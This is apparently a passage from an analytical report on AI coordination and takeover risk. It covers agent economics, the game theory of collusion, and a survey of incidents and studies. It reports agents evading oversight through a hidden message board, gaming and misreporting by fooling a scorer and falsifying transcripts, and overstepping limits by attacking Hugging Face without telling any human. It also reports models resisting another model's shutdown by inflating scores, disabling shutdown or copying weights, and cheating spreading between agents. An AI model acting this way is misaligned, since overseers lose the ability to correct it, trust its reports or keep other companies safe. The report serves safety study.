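The growth depends almost entirely on the gap between earnings and costs, and competition narrows it. If a copy earns $4 from $3 of computing, a company can run similar agents and charge $3.90. Another company charges $3.80, and so on until the price is close to $3. The agent's own copies also push the price down, because 4,096 of them are selling the same service.

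Freelance markets offer some evidence that buyers become more sensitive to price when AI can do part of the work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, covering more than two million contracts on the platform Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired in the jobs most exposed to language models, while their hourly rate became a better predictor and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The study concerns human freelancers, but an unknown AI agent entering such a market would also have little to offer except a low price.

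Actual costs could be much higher than $3 an hour. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per benchmark task, or about $35 an hour. Even at $3 an hour, the copy earning $4 would save nothing if it found work only three-quarters of the time but paid for its server throughout.

Competition from AI systems owned by people therefore removes the surplus that independent ones would need to multiply. Because competition is seldom perfect, an independent agent with a rare skill might stay profitable for a while. But one selling an ordinary service would grow slowly unless it avoided costs that its rivals pay. On stolen processors, a copy earning $3.01 an hour could save all of it and reach $720 in ten days. Milder evasion would also work. If tax, insurance and safety checks added 50 cents an hour to everyone else's costs,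 the market price would settle near $3.50, and a copy that avoided all three would double every 60 days.

This has an awkward consequence for regulation. Rules that raise costs only for operators who obey them widen the margin for agents that don't.

### Identification, liability and limits on ownership

To be useful, barriers would therefore have to affect the agents that evade ordinary costs. Identification is the most developed proposal. Agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol already introduce themselves with "Agent Cards" that list their skills and origin, but Allen and colleagues point out that these are the agents' own claims. The ERC-8004 standard would permanently record such claims and agents' reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, but the records could still be false. An agent would get a bad reputation only after it had done damage, and an anonymous operator could start again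 under a new name.

Allen and colleagues discuss limits that apply before anything goes wrong, such as caps on what a wallet can spend, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly speeds up. These work if someone builds them into the systems an agent has to use. On a decentralised network, no operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse its payments. Finding and stopping what they call "unstoppable autonomous agents" on such networks remains an open research question.

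Liability would give people a reason to watch their agents. Panellists at a crypto industry conference in August 2026 named unclear legal liability among the biggest obstacles to using agents, according to The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026). When an agent has an owner, courts have someone to hold responsible, but liability is harder to assign when an agent funds and runs its own services. In prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, the main dispute was whether people had kept the service running, not who first wrote the code. If an autonomous agent ran such a service, there might be no person to hold liable on that basis.

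Some legal scholars have proposed legal personality for blockchain systems, and Allen and colleagues suggest that it might extend to AI agents. Legal personality would give injured people someone to sue, and a fund to collect from if the law required one. But it usually also brings the right to own property and sign contracts, so an agent would no longer need a human to do these things on its behalf.

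A law could instead bar AI systems from owning assets and require every company, large account and server lease to have an identified human owner who answers for it. Cloud companies and exchanges could enforce much of this through the identity checks that already hinder AI agents. The law's weak point would be people who willingly act as fronts for AI systems, since regulators could catch them only by asking who actually makes the decisions. The law also would not slow the competitive version of disempowerment, in which people and firms legally own every agent but still let the agents decide.

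## What AI systems need in order to coordinate

One AI agent with a wallet and a few rented servers can't take control of the future from humanity. Unless a single system became powerful enough to do it alone, many agents would have to pool their resources. People who fix prices or plan coups also have to work together, and someone often exposes them.

### Four requirements

Suppose a company has one AI agent that buys supplies, another that approves payments and a third that audits both. To divert money together to servers nobody authorised, the three would need overlapping goals, a way to communicate and a reason to trust one another, and each would have to keep the plan secret.

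Agents' goals can overlap without being identical. If the buyer wants to place more orders and the auditor wants to clear its queue, both gain when the auditor stops asking questions. Two agents have something to offer each other unless every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Communication does not require words. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, such as secret meetings, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match one another's moves. AI agents could do either, and might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

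Trust and secrecy are harder, because a member can often do better by betraying the others.

### When cooperation pays

Game theorists study this temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For colluding agents, cooperating means keeping quiet and defecting means reporting the plan. There are four payoffs:

- *T*, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
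- *R*, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, goes to each player if both defect.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets *T* for defecting while the other cooperates, *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both defect, and *S* for cooperating while the other defects, where *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players will both defect in a single round, even though both would prefer *R* to *P*.

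Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It is low if the player is impatient or the two may never meet again. Cooperating for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

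δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

People can change these values to make coordination harder. A bonus for reporting that raises *T* to 9 raises the threshold to 0.75. Erasing agents' memories, or never pairing the same two twice, lowers δ. But a threat to shut down every agent involved, including the one that reports, could backfire, because an agent that will be shut down along with the rest has little reason to report them. The threat lowers *P* (and *S* with it), and at *P* = −5 the threshold drops to 0.2.

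Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is also a stable arrangement, whatever δ is. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes another, in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time. Strategies from different arrangements usually fail to cooperate with each other, so the agents must settle on the same arrangement.

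### Copies of one model

Coordination should be easier for copies of one AI model. They have had the same training, so an arrangement that seems obvious to one probably seems obvious to the rest. A copy can also predict what another will do by asking what it would do itself. If two copies are bound to choose alike, either both cooperate and get *R* or both defect and get *P*, so cooperating is better even in a single round. This leads to cooperation only if the copies reason that way and don't treat each other's choice as already fixed.

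Identical training doesn't guarantee identical interests. Copies that all want a certain disease cured want the same outcome, but those that each want a high score from their own grader are rivals whenever they compete for the same processors. Reward-seeking could divide copies unless training rewards them as a team. On the other hand, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point to reports of an incident in which OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

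### Programs that read each other

People can't inspect one another's intentions, but a program can read another program's code. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a game in which each player submits a program, and each program sees the other's code before it chooses. The pair is in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the simplest example back to work from the 1980s:

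> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Two players who submit this program get 3 points each. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1, because the other player's program then defects too. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round, where players have no later chance to punish defection. But it is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an extra comment in one program's code would be enough to make the other defect.

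A more robust program cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If "both programs cooperate" is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs then find this proof and cooperate.

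Another program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Oesterheld proved that, with suitable settings, these two programs and two related ones all cooperate with one another, so the players needn't agree on a design in advance.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) shows that language-model agents can write short programs that read and respond to each other. Such programs are a few lines long, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about it. But writing these programs only builds trust if the agents are then bound by what they wrote.

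Agents may be able to cooperate with much less information than each other's full source code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player sees only a number indicating how different the two players are. Suppose defecting gains a player 1 point and makes the other lose 3. Each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the gap between the two thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1, is no higher than its own threshold. If both pick 1, they always cooperate. If one player drops to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the gap between the thresholds also makes the other player defect 10% of the time. On average, the first player gains 0.2 points from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's.

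Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent's identity. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they faced a suitable partner. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Real agents may not have such a sharp threshold, but the result suggests that a small increase in what agents know about one another could greatly affect whether they cooperate.

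The same paper proves that this advantage disappears if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees. An AI company might exploit this by secretly training some copies of a model to report collusion. If those copies looked just like the others, no copy could safely trust another.

### Merging goals

Agents that can't trust each other's promises might merge into a single agent. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and work without knowing what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the merged company must still manage people with their own interests.

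Two AI systems could instead build a third, give it everything they own, and make its goal a weighted average of theirs:

*U* = *w* × *U*ₐ + (1 − *w*) × *U*ᵦ

Here *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ measure how well an outcome serves each of the original systems, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first system's goal. Because the new system has exactly the goal they agreed on, the original systems only have to check it while they build it and don't have to supervise it afterwards. Dai thinks this check is much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running, and concludes that a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

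The two systems would first have to agree on *w*, and each would have an incentive to exaggerate what it could achieve alone or to threaten damage if it gets too little. They would also have to make sure the new system pursues the agreed goal. AI developers can't yet do that for their own models, and those models contain no written goal that could be averaged with another's. Systems that wanted to merge safely would have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. They may manage it as they get better at AI research, but merging is a poor guide to what present systems can do.

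If merging becomes practical, it could put controllable systems at a disadvantage. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that a system that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Developers who kept their systems controllable might then lose out to rivals whose systems could merge.

### Keeping the plan secret

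Even agents that trust each other have to avoid exposure. Suppose a plan has 1,200 members and each independently exposes it with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that all of them stay silent is

(1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

A member who is 99.9% reliable sounds safe, yet the plan stays secret only about 30% of the time. Copies of one model, however, do not choose independently. In the extreme case, they all make the same decision:

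| Members | Silence if all choose independently | Silence if all choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 120 | 88.7% | 99.9% |
| 1,200 | 30.1% | 99.9% |
| 12,000 | 0.0006% | 99.9% |

If the 1,200 members were 100 copies each of 12 models, and copies of the same model always made the same choice while different models chose independently, all of them would stay silent 98.8% of the time. That is the same as for 12 independent members, because the probability depends on the number of independent decisions. Real copies fall between the two columns, since they read different documents and work for different users. Correlation can also help people. If a developer succeeds in training a model to report collusion, any copy of that model might report it.

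The calculation assumes that one report is enough. If people believed only one report in ten, the 1,200 independent members would avoid being caught 89% of the time.

### The case against collusion

AI systems from rival makers are trained differently, and their owners often compete. For example, a bank would want to know if its agent noticed another bank's agent hiding losses. An agent whose goals are closer to its owner's than to those of other agents has reason to side with its owner. Idowu and colleagues argue that agents built on the same model are more likely to converge on a collusive strategy. They cite research in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied.

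Owners can also reward AI systems for informing on each other. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, so members race to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, and the other manufacturers were fined a total of €2.93 billion. Immunity avoids the problem with threatening to shut everyone down, because the informer ends up better off than the rest. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar leniency for AI agents, with larger benefits for earlier reports, and bounties for agents that expose others.

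They also list ways this could fail. Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Agents might also punish informers later. A penalty does little to deter an agent that its operator can reset under a new name. An agent that has drifted into collusion without representing it as collusion can't report it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the broadest case in 2022 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He objects to the assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. In his view, whether they collude depends on conditions that designers can choose:

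| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| A few systems are enough | Many systems have to take part |
| The plan can survive a defector | One defector ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and some have opposing goals |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
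| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Someone who wants a reliable engineering plan would have several different systems propose designs and others look for faults. Any critic could expose a deception, so people could get trustworthy answers from systems they don't trust individually.

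Some critics reply that systems far more capable than people would find ways to cooperate whenever they all stood to benefit, including ways that no designer had thought of. Drexler answers that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". He is right that collusion isn't inevitable just because agents are clever, since a clever agent may also see that it would gain by betraying the others. But his argument shows only that people can build groups of AI systems that are unlikely to collude. It is most convincing for systems that answer isolated questions under one designer's control. Commercial agents that remember past jobs, message one another freely and run on a few popular models are much closer to the left-hand column, and no single designer decides how they are connected.

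### What would decide between the two cases

The number of independent decisions depends on which models companies use to monitor their agents. If a bank's trading agents and their monitors all run on one model, a thousand monitors may add little protection. Companies could now publish which models their agents and monitors run on.

Developers could also put many copies of a model into staged plots, vary their roles and documents, and record which ones report the plot. An average reporting rate of 0.1% could mean that one copy in a thousand reports in every plot, which would make large conspiracies fragile, or that all the copies report in one plot out of a thousand, which would hardly affect large conspiracies. The results would be misleading if the copies recognised the plots as tests.

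Collusion without repeated contact also depends on whether agents can tell a reliable partner from an informer. Planted informers should work if a model can't distinguish an ordinary copy of itself from one trained to report collusion. If it can, they would catch only careless agents.

Repeated cooperation depends partly on how long agents' goals and memories last. An agent that cares only about Friday's shipment has a discount factor (δ) near zero, while one that works with the same partners for months may value their future help. Replacing an agent suspected of colluding may not be enough to stop collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that the remaining agents kept their collusive habits, and that collusion re-formed while the incentive remained.

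Finally, rewards for exposing collusion work only if they produce more true reports than false ones and someone acts on the reports. A company whose agents are colluding to raise its prices may prefer not to know, because it benefits from the higher prices.

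## What incidents and experiments show about AI coordination

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test and do not seem to have been seeking power. Many had a version of the test that was impossible to pass honestly.

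The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents’ actions and reasoning and a copy of the message board.

### The OpenAI message board

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in.

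Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and one worked out how to use the store as a message board. That agent posted its first request for help on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

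The agents soon found out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected.

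One agent with an unusually large computing budget became a coordinator. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and divided the problem into three lines of work: replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the record of what agents had done, and tampering with the grading. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed part of the work to other agents. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that began with the coordinator.

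The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared equipment, asked one another to hold off and vetoed plans. When the owner of a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

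The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records there that would show how the scorer worked. They got past several security barriers, reached the company's internal systems and shared private data on the board. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at that stage joined in, with new coordinators assigning the work. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

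### Sacrifice and silence

Some of the agents' experiments could end a run or ruin an agent's chance of passing. The coordinator assigned other agents to recruit volunteers for them, preferably ones with little budget left. One recruit promised to take down its own target program, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the recruit appears to have gone ahead. Another volunteer tried to force a restart of its own environment and promised to report the result, but sent no more messages.

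Some agents described such help as altruistic. But many volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to notice. One volunteer that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". An agent that thought it would probably pass withdrew its experiment minutes before submitting, because the risk outweighed what the others would learn.

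One agent's success also took nothing from another's, so an agent lost little by sharing a discovery. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on others' work. A prisoner's dilemma would have been a much harder test of their cooperation.

No agent tried to warn a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board instead. Agents did occasionally object to what the group was doing. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because the email would have been manipulative.

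This silence is a rough test of whether large conspiracies expose themselves. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting someone, there would have been about a 5% chance that none of them did. Either the true rate was lower, or the agents' choices were not independent. Their choices were likely not independent, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model. The agents also lacked an obvious way to report, so the result might have been different if OpenAI had given them one.

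### Why the agents joined the attack

The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
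| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of them were trying to satisfy a grader, which resembles the reward-seeking that researchers measured in versions of OpenAI's o3. Two-thirds also sought infrastructure or login details. This fits the instrumental argument quite well, because the agents had a narrow goal but still sought access that might be useful for many purposes. Most knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack.

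Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They had more material than three people could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified the record of some commands in about 7% of them, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

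The investigation also did not examine some of the most important questions, such as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from strangers so readily. OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they mention, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

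### Protecting another model from shutdown

The agents on the message board did not report one another, but that was not their job. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested models whose job was to assess another model honestly, in scenarios where an honest assessment would get the other model shut down.

The scenarios take place at a fictional AI company. In one, the tested model scores 20 answers by another model, which will be shut down if its score falls below a threshold. The answers are bad enough to fail. In another, the tested model manages files on a server that is about to shut down, and the other model's weights are among the files it should leave behind. The tested model learns how well the two have worked together, but nobody asks it to protect the other model.

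All eight models in the study sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they thought someone was watching, or copied the model's weights to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model with a good record in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and calling the shutdown unethical. The presence of another model also affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when another model was present, compared with 1% when none was.

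Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know why models did this. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a blog post in which the researchers suggested that the cause could be either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model with solidarity might side with other AI systems against humans, while one that dislikes causing harm might protect humans too.

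*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, tested whether models have a special loyalty to other AI systems. It kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the protection given to humans and to AI systems did not differ significantly. This counts against a special loyalty, though with 50 runs per condition the replication could have missed a modest difference.

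The replication also confirmed that models protect colleagues more when they have worked well together, but the rates were less stable. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different numbers when they reran their own tests on it. Across five sizes of the open model Qwen 3.5, larger versions generally protected colleagues less, but not consistently.

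In both studies the threatened model does nothing, so neither shows two models cooperating. The results are more relevant to plans to have AI systems monitor one another, because a monitor that softens its report to spare another model can leave a dangerous system running even if the two never conspired.

### How cheating spreads

AI agents can also act together without an agreement, by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if its code returned the wrong answer that the test expected.

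Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The experiments below used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record with only honest work | 4% |
| Team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |
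| Accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 82% |
| Unlabelled cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 20% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it judged, so about a third of agents cheated even after seeing a cheat fail. One reason may be that the record showed them a method that worked on the faulty test. But permission seems to have mattered more. When Vaid told single agents only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no example to copy. Among agents who had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

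Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six others. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11% of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The same openness to influence made warnings effective if they came early. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest teammate posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. This matters for whether a large group of AI systems could keep a secret, because agents that read the same record don't choose independently. A single accepted violation can lead most of them to join in, and one or two objections can prevent that.

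Cheating did not spread far beyond the original setting. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent continued from written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread among language models working in groups. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it is too early to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

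### Collusion in words and in actions

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested for deliberate collusion in teams of agents that were supposed to serve a common goal, such as allocating software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals. It compared the results of teams in which two agents shared a private channel with those of teams that had only a public one.

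They measured collusion in two ways. An AI judge read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. Separately, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how far its reward fell short of the best it could have earned, given what the others did. They then compared the pair with the rest of the team:

Coalition advantage = (average regret of the other agents) − (average regret of the pair)

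If the others fell 0.3 short on average and the pair fell 0.1 short, the advantage would be 0.2. The researchers tested 19 models, first with only the private channel and then also with an instruction to maximise the pair's combined reward:

| Change from a team without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
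| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because any rise counted, however small. If the channel made no difference and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which might have helped them even without any attempt to exploit the others. The result for instructed agents would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

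Even instructed agents often planned in their messages to favour themselves and then chose actions that didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across models, the judge's scores for how suspicious the conversations were had a slight negative correlation with the advantage the pair gained.

One reason is that colluding successfully takes skill. When colluding agents claimed authority or offered favours to get their way, they sometimes all went for the same attractive job and ended up worse off. Success also depended on which agents were colluding. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they had few useful actions available. An AI system that controls a bottleneck therefore deserves closer monitoring than its messages alone would suggest.

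The gap between what agents say and what they do may narrow as they improve. The OpenAI agents worked together on ambitious projects for several days, whereas the agents in Colosseum talked for a few rounds and then made one set of choices. For now, a monitor that reads only messages will flag some agents that do no harm and miss others that do. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

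### AI sellers and high prices

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. When two shops sell the same product, undercutting should push its price down almost to cost. But if each learns that the other will retaliate against a price cut, both may leave prices high.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 periods. Each had access to the previous 100 periods of market history and to its own notes. They kept prices above the competitive level, but their products differed somewhat, which softens competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case of identical products.

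The outcome depended on the agents' setup. Sellers that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Other sellers saw only summaries of past results and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities that a program used to draw their prices. When two of these sellers competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. Their instructions did not tell them to coordinate on high prices.

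When sellers with different setups met, they sometimes fell into a pattern the researchers call "anchor-and-harvest". One seller might hold its price at $10 while the other learns to charge $9 and takes the customers. Occasionally the first seller drops below $9 to make some sales, then returns to $10. Neither price is stable, but both stay well above cost.

Conventional learning algorithms can keep prices high too. Bichler and colleagues also ran 28 pairings of seven such algorithms. Most ended with competitive prices, but when an algorithm called UCB played against itself, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum. High prices therefore don't show that agents understand each other or intend to collude. The researchers avoid the word "collusion", partly because it has a specific meaning in law.

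Price coordination also harms different people than coordination that would threaten human control. Customers pay more while the sellers' owners profit, so it could become common even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site digi.no, reports that an Anthropic experiment with groups of agents produced both price cooperation and sabotage.

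### From a shared task to a lasting coalition

An AI coalition that could take control of the future from humanity would have to last longer than a test. The OpenAI agents that left notes for one another typically ran for hours or days, but the practice continued after they stopped. Forlini traces it to a training run in May. In early July, OpenAI discovered a message board and replaced the software store that held it, which erased the messages. Within days, new agents had built another board. After 13 July, a later group of agents found that board and adopted its method of signing messages.

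In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described another message board, made up of some 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been looking up answers on the web, and they used the wiki to share those answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts believe these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

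So unsanctioned coordination can return after people remove it, especially where similar agents face similar tasks. As far as the evidence shows, the agents built each board to complete their current tasks, and newcomers joined because it helped with theirs, rather than as part of a continuing organisation with a plan.

There is less evidence of coalitions between agents from different makers. The agents in the Hugging Face attack all seem to have come from OpenAI. *Sticky Collusion* offers the best test, with models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two agents had to check each other's work and approve it only after reading a complete log, but the logs were too long to send. They earned points for correct verdicts, so approving usually earned them more than following the rule. Once a pair was approving work without the log, the researchers replaced one agent with a new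 one from another maker. The pair went back to breaking the rule within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

Agents can therefore collude without sharing a maker. But these pairs colluded only to waive a rule that nobody could follow. Wiping both agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case. It also stopped when the researchers removed its cause by letting complete logs through. Agents that had been colluding then rejected almost all of the faulty work that the researchers planted.

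The OpenAI incident, Vaid's experiments and *Sticky Collusion* share a cause. In each, agents faced a requirement they could not meet honestly and had a reason to appear to meet it. The results are still relevant because impossible targets are common in ordinary workplaces. They also suggest that developers could prevent some collusion by fixing broken tasks and giving agents an accepted way to report them.

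Together, this evidence shows that hundreds of AI agents can organise themselves within days, divide up work, make sacrifices for the group and break into another company's systems without any of them telling a human. It does not show that agents from different makers would form a lasting coalition to gain power. The OpenAI agents gained extensive access and used it mainly to look for clues about a test. The evidence would be more worrying if it showed agents keeping such access after their tasks were over, sharing it with other companies' AI systems and continuing to cooperate when each could have gained by leaving.

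## How AI systems could take control without force

Even if some AI systems kept their access after their tasks were over, built up savings and formed a lasting alliance, people wouldn't automatically lose power. Someone who gets rich can do more without necessarily leaving their neighbours with less. Anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain why people would lose power when AI systems gain it.

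### From AI power to human disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, assumes that AI systems seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks the neglected question of what would follow.

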